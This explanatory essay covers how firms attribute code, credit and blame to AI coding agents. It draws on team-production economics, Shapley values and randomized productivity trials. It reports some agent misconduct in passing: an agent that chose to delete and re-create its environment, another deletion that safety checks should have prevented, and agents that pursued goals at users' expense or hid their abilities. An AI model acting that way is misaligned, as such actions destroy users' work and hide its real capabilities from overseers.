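# Why organizations struggle to attribute output to AI agents, and what that implies for oversight

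## Three questions about work done with an AI agent

Attribution means identifying the people or things that produced a result. In software, this was simpler when a person typed every line, because an employer could look up whom to credit or question. AI agents complicate this. They are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with limited human direction, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. At some large firms, they now write most of the code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, above 80% as of May 2026.

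Such a percentage shows who or what typed the code, but not how much better off the firm is for having used the agent or who is responsible when the code fails. People often confuse these three questions. A fictional case with round numbers helps to distinguish them.

### A software change, from request to outage

A firm sells dental clinics an online booking system that runs on the firm's computers. Programmers write the system's source code, the text that tells those computers what to do, and keep it in a shared store called a repository. The repository keeps every past version of each file and records the name of the account that saved it.

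The clinics want the system to remind patients of their appointments. Ruth, an engineer at the firm, describes the work in a short ticket. Each patient should get a text message the day before an appointment, and nobody should get the same message twice. She assigns the ticket to an agent, much as she would to a colleague.

Ruth's agent begins by making a branch, a separate copy of the code that it can change without affecting the version the clinics use. *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes this routine for the coding agent made by GitHub, a company that hosts code repositories. GitHub's agent can study the repository, draw up a plan, change the code in a temporary computing environment and run tests there. A test is a small program that runs part of the main program and checks whether the result is as expected. Ruth's agent writes both the reminder feature and its tests, and saves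 its work in commits, which are sets of changes each stored with an author, a time and a short message.

To prevent duplicates, the agent's code logs every reminder it sends and reads the whole log before each round. All the tests pass. The log in the tests holds twenty entries, so reading it takes no noticeable time.

Ruth reads the code, edits some of it, and rewords the message. The agent had scheduled the reminders to go out in one nightly round. Ruth changes this to a round every five minutes, so that patients who book late get a reminder too. Of the 400 lines in the finished change, the agent wrote 380, or 95%, and Ruth wrote 20.

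The change then goes forward as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone submits for review before it joins the shared code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked the agent for the work does not count, and another reviewer must approve. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says this keeps the review independent. Ruth had asked the agent for the work, so her colleague Daniel reads the diff, a display of the lines that the change adds and removes, and clicks "approve". Ruth then merges the branch into the shared code, and the firm deploys the new version to "production", the live system of computers that serve the clinics.

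The reminders work for four weeks, but the log grows by 100,000 entries a day, and by the end of the month each round must read nearly three million entries. On a busy Monday morning one round takes longer than five minutes, so the next begins before it finishes. The rounds pile up until the database has no capacity left for anything else. For three hours the clinics cannot see their appointments, and five engineers stop their other work to find out why.

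### Provenance: who produced the code

Provenance is the record of who or what produced a piece of work, and from which instructions. For the reminders, the agent produced 380 lines from Ruth's ticket, and Ruth produced 20. Daniel's approval doesn't change that record. Camargo (2026) makes this point in *It Is Not My Code Anymore* with a fictional example in which a model writes a division by zero, a developer skims and approves the change, and a student later cannot enroll at a university. The developer requested and accepted the code, but the model still produced the faulty expression.

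A firm wants provenance mainly so that it can fix problems. The engineers who face the stalled booking system have probably never seen the reminder code. They need to find which change caused the problem and what that change was for. The ticket matters as much as the code, because an engineer who deleted the log without knowing its purpose would restore the system but start sending patients the same message repeatedly.

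Delay makes this harder, as Microsoft found in November 2026, when an outage cut users off from email and other services. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the fault to a July update that had passed its load tests and run for more than three months without trouble. The tests had focused on weaker machines, on which the flaw was milder. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the fault: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Because the change was months old, Microsoft's usual tools for undoing recent updates could not quickly reverse it, and engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behavior. The repair depended on the code's history, whether a person or an AI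 agent had written it.

However, provenance does not establish cause. The booking system failed because the agent's code read the entire log each time it ran, and Ruth's schedule ran it every five minutes. Reading three million entries once a night could have gone unnoticed, and running the code every five minutes would have been harmless if it had looked up only the patients due for a message. Ruth's part in the failure was a single line, so the ratio of 380 lines to 20 does not show how much she or the agent contributed to it.

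An agent can also help cause a failure without writing any code. After a run of outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026, the company said that AI tools had played a part in only one of them and that none involved AI-written code. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon attributed that outage to an engineer who followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The *Financial Times*, however, reported that an internal document had at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting that was to discuss it. Even by Amazon's account, a count of AI-written lines would have been zero, despite the agent's part in the outage.

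### Marginal contribution: what the agent was worth

The agent's marginal contribution is the difference between the output the firm obtained with the agent and the output it would have obtained without the agent. The second amount is a counterfactual that nobody can observe for a single piece of work, so firms estimate it.

Ruth estimates that writing the reminders by hand would have taken her six hours, and Daniel's review another half hour. With the agent, she spent three and a half hours on the ticket, the reading and the edits. Daniel's review took an hour, because Ruth could not explain the agent's code as readily as her own. Using the agent therefore cut their total time from an estimated 6.5 hours to 4.5, an uplift in speed of about 1.4. If their working time had shrunk in proportion to the lines they typed, the uplift would have been 20.

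The outage makes even this modest figure uncertain. Five engineers lost three hours each, or fifteen hours in all. If Ruth would have built the log just as carelessly by hand, the outage would have happened anyway and the agent still saved two hours. If she would have seen the problem, using the agent lost the firm a net thirteen hours, not counting what the clinics lost. Ruth might also never have started on the reminders without an agent. GitHub recommends its agent for such tasks, which a team might not otherwise have the resources to start. In that case, the proper comparison would be between having reminders and not having them, and hours saved would be the wrong measure.

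Real measurements have the same problem. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that seven of its technical staff finished the tasks they did with a coding agent 1.5 to 13 times faster. It treated those figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, since a person who does some tasks ten times faster probably does not create ten times as much value. The Next Web reported that the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the median member of the research staff estimated about four times the output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warns against treating eight times the code as eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that adopting agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull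 requests by 23% across some 700 firms, but the amount of finished work the firms delivered did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

Firms want the figure for budgets and staffing, and some have already acted on a version of it. Block, Jack Dorsey's company, cut 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, early in 2026 and tied the decision to productivity gains from AI, as Roytburg notes. Such decisions depend heavily on the choice of measure. A manager who treated the agent's 95% share of the lines as its contribution could conclude that Ruth's team needs only a twentieth of its people. The agent saved two hours out of six and a half, which doesn't justify a cut that large.

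### Accountability: who answers for the outage

Accountability is one party's duty to another to explain an outcome, correct it and bear the consequences, whether or not the first party caused it alone. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) uses the definition by political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires an actor, a forum that may question and judge the actor, an obligation on the actor to explain and justify its conduct, and consequences. After the Monday outage, the firm is the actor and the clinics are one forum. Inside the firm, Ruth and Daniel answer to their manager.

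The agent bears no accountability under this scheme, even though it typed 95% of the lines. It can produce an explanation of its code when prompted, but the firm cannot dismiss it or withhold its pay, and it has no money to compensate a clinic.

Knowing who or what produced the code does not settle how duties divide among the people involved. Camargo asks separately who introduced a defect, which checks should have caught it, who owed the user a working service, and who must restore that service, and he notes that each question can have a different answer. The engineers on call had to get the booking system running again although they had done nothing to break it. Ruth has to explain the schedule, and Daniel has to explain his approval. The firm may have to pay the clinics whether or not it disciplines anyone. If the law requires that payment as compensation for harm, the firm's duty to pay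 is called liability.

Companies hold people accountable even when an agent did the work. In December 2025 one of Amazon's cloud services suffered a brief interruption. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a *Financial Times* report that the company's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. Amazon rejected the story and blamed "user error" in setting access controls, which it said could have happened with any tool. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an agent can carry out a deletion that a person's mistake over permissions made possible. Amazon's remedy, compulsory peer review for access to production, was aimed at people.

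Developers mostly seem to accept this arrangement. In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had the same developers work with AI assistants at three levels of autonomy. As the AI wrote more, the developers attributed the code more to the AI and felt less responsible for it, but they were just as willing to accept accountability for systems in production. The experiment involved no real failures, so it doesn't show whether they would still be willing after an outage. At least one developer has accepted accountability after a failure. His work with an AI tool ended in a deletion that safety checks should have prevented, and he told Fortune (2026) that the assistants save a lot of time and that he hoped others would learn from "mistakes I made".

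Accepting accountability is easier than exercising it. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes an experienced programmer who treats every line as his own responsibility, and a developer who admits to leaving most of the code unread. A pull request looks the same in either case. Farrag and Saber point out that an approval shows that someone with authority approved the change, but not what that person understood. Daniel may have thought hard about how the log would grow, or he may have only looked at whether the checks passed. A survey of 300 engineering leaders suggests that the second is common. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the engineers fully understand it, according to *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The survey came from Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, and it relies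 on what managers believe about their teams.

The firm needs to know whether Daniel had a real chance to catch the fault before it can discipline him fairly. It can compensate the clinics knowing only what it promised them and what they lost.

### How far one failure spreads

If the firm had kept poor records that attributed all 400 lines to Ruth, the repair would take longer. The firm could still estimate what agents are worth to it by comparing many projects done with and without them. Ruth would still answer for the change if the firm had [a rule](#) that whoever requests a change owns it.

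Doubt about the two hours also doesn't delay the response on the Monday morning, since the engineers can restore the service and the firm can pay the clinics without knowing whether the agent was worth its cost. A firm with flawless records but nobody assigned to act on them would be in a harder position, because it would know exactly where the fault came from and still have no one responsible for fixing it.

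Contribution and cause are harder to separate from each other, because both depend on counterfactuals. To value the agent's contribution, the firm must estimate how the month would have gone without the agent. To divide the blame for the outage, it must consider what would have happened if the agent's code had run nightly, or if Ruth had kept her schedule but the code had been better. The code and the schedule were each harmless without the other. When a result, whether a profit or an outage, needs both parts, there may be no single correct way to divide it between them.

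A week of American outages in November 2026 shows how these questions get mixed up in practice. AI models had been finding security flaws faster than staff could safely fix them, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched fixes to failures at several banks and at the National Security Agency. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, found responsibility between human and AI "hard to pin down". Perhaps the tools had overstated the danger, or people had approved fixes in bulk without checking them, or managers had pushed for speed. These doubts about cause affect whom a bank should reprimand, but they matter much less to whether it owes its customers a working account.

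Oversight, the means by which people check, limit, stop and correct what agents do, depends on how far failing to answer one of these questions prevents an organization from answering the others. If someone can be held accountable before credit and blame are divided, a firm can name the person who answers for Ruth's reminders before the agent starts writing them. Otherwise, naming that person may only decide in advance who takes the blame.

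## Why jointly produced work has no single correct division of credit

Economists studied the problem of dividing a joint result in the 1970s and 1980s, when every member of a team was a person.

### Output that is not a sum of parts

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, imagined two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. If each man carried his own boxes, their employer could weigh each man's pile. But when they lift every crate together, there is only one pile, and the employer cannot tell from its weight how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production, in which the output is not the sum of separate outputs from each input.

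In team production, the value of one man's extra hour depends on what his partner does, whereas when outputs are separate it adds the same weight regardless. Often the two inputs are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. This is true of Ruth and her agent. A clear ticket is worth more when an agent can act on it within minutes, and the agent's code is worth more when Ruth notices that patients who book late would get no reminder.

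Alchian and Demsetz argued that firms exist to deal with this difficulty by monitoring workers. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmstrom and the black box of the firm* explains that an employer who knows exactly who does what can pay each worker enough to bring out the right effort and keep the rest as profit. But Rauh (2018) notes that an employer who sees only each person's output will catch everyone who slacks and also punish people who were merely unlucky.

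Monitoring lets the employer set wages without deciding how much of the credit for a crate belongs to each worker. A software firm can record far more than a loading dock can, but even a perfect record of what Ruth and her agent each did would not determine how to divide credit for the feature they built together.

### Ten features and fifteen units of credit

Suppose that Ruth, working alone, finishes four features a month, all equally valuable to the firm. The agent, working alone, finishes one that the clinics can use. Together they finish ten. These figures form a small production function, a rule that gives the output for each combination of inputs. Estimates of what AI adds to AI research rely on larger production functions.

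If the firm cancelled the agent, output would fall from ten features to four, so the agent's marginal contribution is six features. If Ruth left, output would fall from ten to one, so hers is nine. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 15 features, and the firm has only ten.

The extra five come from counting the jointly produced features twice. Ruth and the agent would finish five features if they worked separately. The other five exist only because they work together, so removing either one removes all five. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes the extreme case, where a good result requires both people's effort. Each person's marginal product is then the whole value of the result, and the output can't pay both of them that much. Blame also adds up to more than the whole when a fault has two necessary causes.

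The sum can also be too small. If two testing tools catch mostly the same bugs, the firm loses little by dropping only one of them, and adding the two small losses would badly understate the loss from dropping both.

A manager could make the credit add up to ten by choosing an order in which to count the two. If Ruth is counted first, she gets 4 and the agent gets 6. If the agent is counted first, it gets 1 and Ruth gets 9. Ruth happened to join the firm before the agent, but that is a poor reason to give her less than half the credit.

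### The Shapley value

In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed avoiding the choice of order by averaging over all possible orders. Ruth adds 4 if she comes first and 9 if she comes second, so she gets 6.5. The agent adds 1 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so it gets 3.5. These two Shapley values sum to 10.

The averaging follows from a few conditions. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state the theorem that exactly one division hands out the full output and satisfies the axioms of symmetry, dummy player and additivity. Applying each axiom to the ten features shows what it does.

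Additivity means that dividing a total part by part gives each member the same overall share as dividing it all at once. The firm can therefore divide credit separately for three groups of features: four that Ruth could have finished alone, one that the agent could have finished alone, and five that needed both. Under the dummy player axiom, someone who adds nothing beyond what they could do alone gets only that amount. The agent adds nothing to the first group and Ruth adds nothing to the second, so Ruth gets credit for four features and the agent for one. Under symmetry, members who contribute equally get equal shares. Neither could have produced any of the remaining five features without the other, so each gets credit for 2.5.

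Symmetry is the most debatable of these here. It ignores how long Ruth worked, what the agent cost and which of them would be harder to replace. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* describes the axioms as a way to define a player's expected payoff in a cooperative game, where players can join forces and share the winnings. An agent neither bargains for a share nor spends one. A firm may still find an equal split of the joint gain fair, but nothing in the three production figures requires it. Other rules also divide all ten features:

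| Rule for dividing ten features | Ruth | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 |
| In proportion to what each finishes alone | 8 | 2 |
| In proportion to marginal contributions | 6 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| In proportion to lines typed, if the agent types 95% | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as part of the team. Suppose no feature can go live without Daniel's review, and the firm adds him to the calculation. Averaging over the six possible orders now gives Daniel about 4.2 features, Ruth 3.7 and the agent 2.2. The agent's share has dropped by more than a third, although its work is the same. Daniel gets the largest share because nothing goes live without him, even if he barely reads the code.

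Cancelling the agent would still lose the firm six features. Suppose the agent costs as much per month as four features are worth. A manager who compared that cost with the agent's Shapley value of 3.5 would cancel it, giving up six features to save the value of four. The Shapley value is a convention for dividing a result that already exists, and it does not predict what happens when a contributor leaves. Even the figure of six assumes that Ruth would go back to working alone. If she could finish nine features with a rival agent, the firm would lose only one feature by switching.

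Averages can mislead a buyer too. Suppose Ruth produces four features alone, ten with one agent, 15 with two running at once, and 17 with three. The three agents together add 13 features, an average of about 4.3 each. Each agent costs the equivalent of four features, so a manager looking at the average might keep all three. But the third agent adds only two features, because Ruth has little time left to read its code, and the firm would do better without it.

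### Why shares cannot give everyone the right incentive

Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that when team members share out everything they earn and nobody can observe individual effort, no division of the earnings gives everyone a good reason to work. Moral hazard here is the temptation to do too little when others bear part of the loss. Under these conditions, a firm cannot justify an arbitrary division of credit on the grounds that it motivates everyone.

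Suppose two engineers own a small business together. Each could work an extra hour, which would earn the business $100 and cost the engineer $60 worth of free time. Both hours are worth working, but if the engineers split the earnings equally, each would give up $60 to receive $50, so neither works the hour. Raising one engineer's share to 70% would persuade her, but would leave her partner only $30 for an extra hour. An engineer will work every hour that costs her less than $100 only if she receives the full $100, which requires a 100% share of the earnings, and the two engineers cannot both have that.

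Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the general argument. Total surplus is highest when each member works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it adds to output:

*marginal cost of effort = marginal output*

A member who receives a share of output stops earlier, when

*marginal cost of effort = share of each extra dollar × marginal output*

The two conditions agree only if each member's share is 1, meaning that every member receives the whole of each extra dollar. This is impossible with more than one member, because the shares must sum to 1 when the whole output is divided among the members.

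Border calls this version a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules. His full proof also covers rules with a jump, such as a bonus for reaching a target. When output falls slightly short, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. In a team of ten, those cuts add up to roughly ten times the missing output. But the team must still pay out everything it did produce, so total pay can fall only by the missing output.

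The solution is to let someone outside the team keep the money. Suppose an owner promises each engineer $70 if the business earns the full $200 from their two extra hours, and nothing otherwise. An engineer who skips the hour saves $60 but loses $70, so both work. But if each expects the other to skip, both skip. The owner also makes $60 when both work but $100 when only one does, and so has a reason to hope that one fails. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that such contracts do not generally lead people who dislike risk to put in the best level of effort.

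Holmström's result also depends on the team having a single measure of output. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that efficient sharing without an outsider is almost always possible when output has enough separate dimensions. For two people who each make one choice, three dimensions are enough.

Hidden effort and double counting are different problems. In the example of the two engineers, each extra hour adds a separate $100, so credit would be clear if anyone could see who had worked. Better records would solve the engineers' problem, but they would not settle how to divide credit for the five features that Ruth and the agent could finish only together.

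Even a well-designed bonus is a poor guide to who deserves credit. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024) find in *Contracts for Teams under Imperfect Observability* that the best contracts pay people in proportion to their own productivity and to how well their work complements that of productive colleagues. An engineer's incentive pay could therefore rise because a colleague improved, even if the engineer's own work stayed the same.

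### When one member of the team is software

An AI agent has no free time to protect and no use for a bonus, so economists who model it often assume that it never slacks. It can still serve its user badly in ways that more pay would not fix. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that although agents optimize, nobody can be sure what they are optimizing, because developers cannot write down every goal, just as employers cannot write a complete contract. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that some AI agents have pursued one goal at their user's expense or hidden their true abilities.

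Some models do respond to payoffs described in a prompt. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned Holmström's problem into a text game. A model could keep a small reward for itself or pay to uncover a hidden hazard that threatened another player. Malenfant varied the cost of looking and the model's share of the team's reward, and calculated the share above which looking was in the model's own interest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when its share was just below that threshold and always looked when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the cases where looking was against its own interest, although it had calculated the payoffs correctly.

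These rewards were only numbers in a prompt, whereas Holmström's limit applies to money, which a firm can pay out only once. A firm could tell each of ten agents that it will receive the team's entire reward, without paying anything. Whether that would improve their work depends on how developers trained the models, and could differ from one model to the next.

The money still matters to the people who direct and check the agent. Suppose an hour of careful reading by Daniel would cut the chance of an outage like the Monday one from 10% to 2%. Five engineers each spent three hours on that outage, so his hour would save the firm an expected 1.2 hours of work, even before counting the clinics' losses. If Daniel is one of the five, he can expect to save only 0.24 hours of his own time. Reading the code is worthwhile for the firm but not for him, and his manager cannot easily see whether he did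 it.

Agents can make this problem worse. An engineer who writes code by hand has to think about at least some of it. When an agent writes the code, understanding it becomes a separate job that she can skip, and the finished feature may look the same either way.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains why rewarding people for visible output can fail. Another performance measure is useful only if it reveals something more about what the person did. Daniel's click on "approve" reveals little, whereas asking him how fast the log will grow would reveal more. Holmström also warns against strong financial incentives inside firms, citing the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. A firm that paid for each merged pull request could likewise get many merges and little careful review.

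### Direct and total effects

A manager deciding whether to buy an agent could reasonably ignore the division of credit. The firm needs to know whether the total gain from having the agent would exceed its cost. In Ruth's case, that gain is six features.

The direct effect, what the agent adds while everyone else works as before, may be much smaller. Suppose the agent finishes one feature on its own and Ruth finishes three more in the hours it frees. She and the agent also add three small improvements that nobody would otherwise have started. Daniel spends so long reviewing all this that he finishes one fewer feature of his own. The total is 1 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 6. Counting only the agent's unaided work would give one, and counting only the output of Ruth's projects would give seven.

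An AI agent can also affect colleagues who never use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work one after another. Each can see whether the person before them made an effort, while the manager sees only whether the project succeeds. The manager can set pay so that anyone who sees the previous worker slack will slack too. This keeps people working, because slacking would spread to everyone after them and probably ruin the project. An AI agent that always works stops the slacking from spreading. A worker who expects an agent later in the sequence therefore risks less by slacking, so the manager must pay that worker more to motivate them.

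In the three-person version of this model, the manager does best by never replacing the middle worker and replacing the first and last only some of the time. The first and middle workers' wages rise, and the manager may leave some AI capacity unused. The manager would even prefer an AI that sometimes slacked. The model is stylized, and few software teams work in such a strict sequence. But it shows how a firm could replace a worker with an equally capable agent and save less than that worker's wage.

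An experiment can in principle estimate the total effect without tracing any of these routes. A firm could choose 20 of 40 similar teams at random, give them agents, and compare the average value of what the two groups produce. Random choice matters because teams that volunteer for agents may differ from the others in ways that affect their output. If the teams with agents averaged ten features and the rest averaged four, the firm would estimate the gain at six features per team, with some uncertainty due to chance. It would not need to know how much of the gain came from Ruth's freed hours or whether the agent deserved 3.5 features of credit.

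The result would describe agents as those teams used them. Cheng and colleagues warn that researchers who study firms with poorly deployed AI may wrongly conclude that AI cannot raise productivity. The experiment should also compare whole teams. If Ruth had an agent and Daniel, who reviewed her code, did not, the agent would slow his work and make her advantage over him look larger than the firm's gain. The experiment also has to last long enough for faults to appear. Ruth's reminders would have counted as a success in a three-week trial because they failed after four weeks.

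## What randomized experiments show about AI and developer productivity

Ruth can't fairly compare how long it takes to write the reminders with and without the agent, because by the second attempt she would already know how the feature works. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning many tasks, or many people, to AI or no AI and comparing the two groups.

### How chance supplies the missing comparison

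Suppose Ruth has 200 tickets and chooses which ones go to the agent. She will probably give it the routine ones and keep the awkward ones, so the agent will look fast because its tickets were easy. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks observed differ systematically from those left out.

If she flips a coin for each ticket instead, both piles will hold roughly the same mix of easy and hard work. The average time on the tickets she does by hand then estimates how long the agent's tickets would have taken without the agent. The usual measure is:

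*change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1*

A result of −20% means that tasks took 80% as long with AI, so the work was 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8). A result of +20% means that AI made tasks take 20% longer.

Even with random assignment, chance can leave one group of tasks harder than the other, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval. They calculate this range by a method that would capture the true average effect in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. When the interval includes zero, they can't rule out that AI made no difference, nor can they rule out the effects at either end of the interval.

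A randomized experiment always measures an average effect. Ruth's firm could use one to estimate how much time the agent saves on tickets like hers, but not to determine whether it saved two hours on the reminders.

### The first trials

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) describe a 2022 trial in which 95 freelance programmers each had to write a small web server, a program that answers requests for web pages. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub's Copilot, which then suggested code as the programmer typed, and the other 50 to work without it. A server counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

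Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Those who finished with Copilot were about 2.3 times as fast.

Giving everyone the same short job made the times easy to compare, but it removed most of what makes Ruth's work hard, since nobody had to fit the server into an existing system or keep it running for a month. Ruth's reminders, like the finished servers, passed all their tests. The averages also leave out the 25 people who did not finish. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish when they would otherwise have given up, their slow times raised the Copilot group's average time and made the tool look less useful than it was.

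Trials inside companies come closer to ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three such trials, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot in 2022 or 2023. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week.

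Many developers who received access did not use it. At Microsoft only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails months later to bring the share to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users would have brought selection effects back in, because keen developers may differ from the rest. Cui and colleagues instead compared everyone who had been offered Copilot with everyone who had not, and scaled up the difference to allow for the non-users. For example, if an offer raises average output by 10% and only 40% of people take it up, the users must have gained 25%, provided that the offer did nothing for anyone else. The scaling magnifies chance differences as well, so the intervals are wide:

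| Company | Estimated change in pull requests among users | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Another trial at Accenture was abandoned when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Its estimate was negative and very imprecise, and including it lowers the combined figure to 21%.

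Other field results are weaker. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, by Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), lists two reports of field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests. One is *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a 2024 preview of the Microsoft and Accenture trials. It estimated increases of 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture, but called them only suggestive. The later analysis added the third company and gave more weight to the weeks in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. The Microsoft trial therefore appears in the literature both as a null result and as part of a significant one.

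In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave some engineers at a large software company access to Copilot for three weeks. The estimated effect on pull requests was close to zero. But a quarter of the people who were supposed to work without AI tried it anyway, and a quarter of those who were supposed to use it never did. Some engineers spent much of the three weeks in planning, on call or on vacation. Only 106 people completed the study, including 42 who already used Copilot and served as a separate comparison. A trial this small and short could easily have missed a gain of 10% or 20%.

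Counting pull requests has another weakness, which is that AI can change what a pull request contains. Ruth could submit the reminders as one pull request or as four. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. That is harder to assume now that an agent can write the whole pull request than it was when the tool only completed lines of code.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

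Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Their paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reports a trial of 16 developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, reported their hours and earned $150 an hour. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with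 AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and the tasks took about two hours each on average.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The plain averages show a larger gap of 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

*log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error*

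where *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The term with δ accounts for how hard the developer expected the task to be, so β measures the difference AI made between tasks of similar expected length. A β of about 0.17 corresponds to 19% more time.

### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, that would have meant about 80 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate was 119. The predictions Becker and colleagues collected from outside experts were even further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

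The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Their mistake was in comparing each task with a version of it that they never carried out. Their impressions of effort may also have misled them. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another admitted to browsing Twitter while the model generated code. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Some may have been glad to give up a little speed for easier work, which could be a sensible choice even if they knew about the slowdown.

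Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In the 2022 trial, Peng and colleagues asked the programmers who had used Copilot how much it had raised their productivity. Their average estimate was 35%, well below the measured gain. The programmers who had worked without Copilot also guessed 35% on average after watching a one-minute video about it, so using the tool for about an hour had not made the average estimate more accurate. Because estimates can be too high or too low, a firm cannot correct its developers' estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

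### Why AI might have slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, surveys and interviews. They found evidence for five of them and against six, and could not settle the other ten.

Three of the five concern the setting. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large and old, averaging more than a million lines of code and about ten years of history, and developers reported that the models worked poorly with that complexity. Much of what a contributor had to know was not written down. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions, and that the model had no access to that information.

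The fourth explanation is that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all said they had to modify the code they accepted. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did the work by hand. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

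The fifth factor, over-optimism, helps explain why the other four mattered. Nobody had to use AI, so developers could have stopped when it was wasting their time, but those who believed it was saving them time had no reason to.

Most of the explanations with the least support attributed the slowdown to flaws in the experiment. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. Cheating appeared in only three of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden. Developers who finished every assigned task were still 21% slower with AI. Measuring time by the length of the screen recordings instead of self-reported hours barely changed the result.

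The most important unsettled explanation for the slowdown may be that AI led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, although chance could account for the difference. If the additional code included extra tests or documentation, the slowdown would look worse than it was, but not if developers only wrote longer code that did the same thing. Splitting the 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too few in each to test such explanations firmly.

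### How far the slowdown generalizes

Sixteen people are a small sample, and a different sixteen might have produced a different answer. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that repeated trials could plausibly find anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, assuming that effects vary between trials about as much as they do in medicine and economics. The same analysis puts the probability of an average slowdown at 66% to 79%. These results considerably weaken the case for a general slowdown, but they don't change the estimate for these 16 developers.

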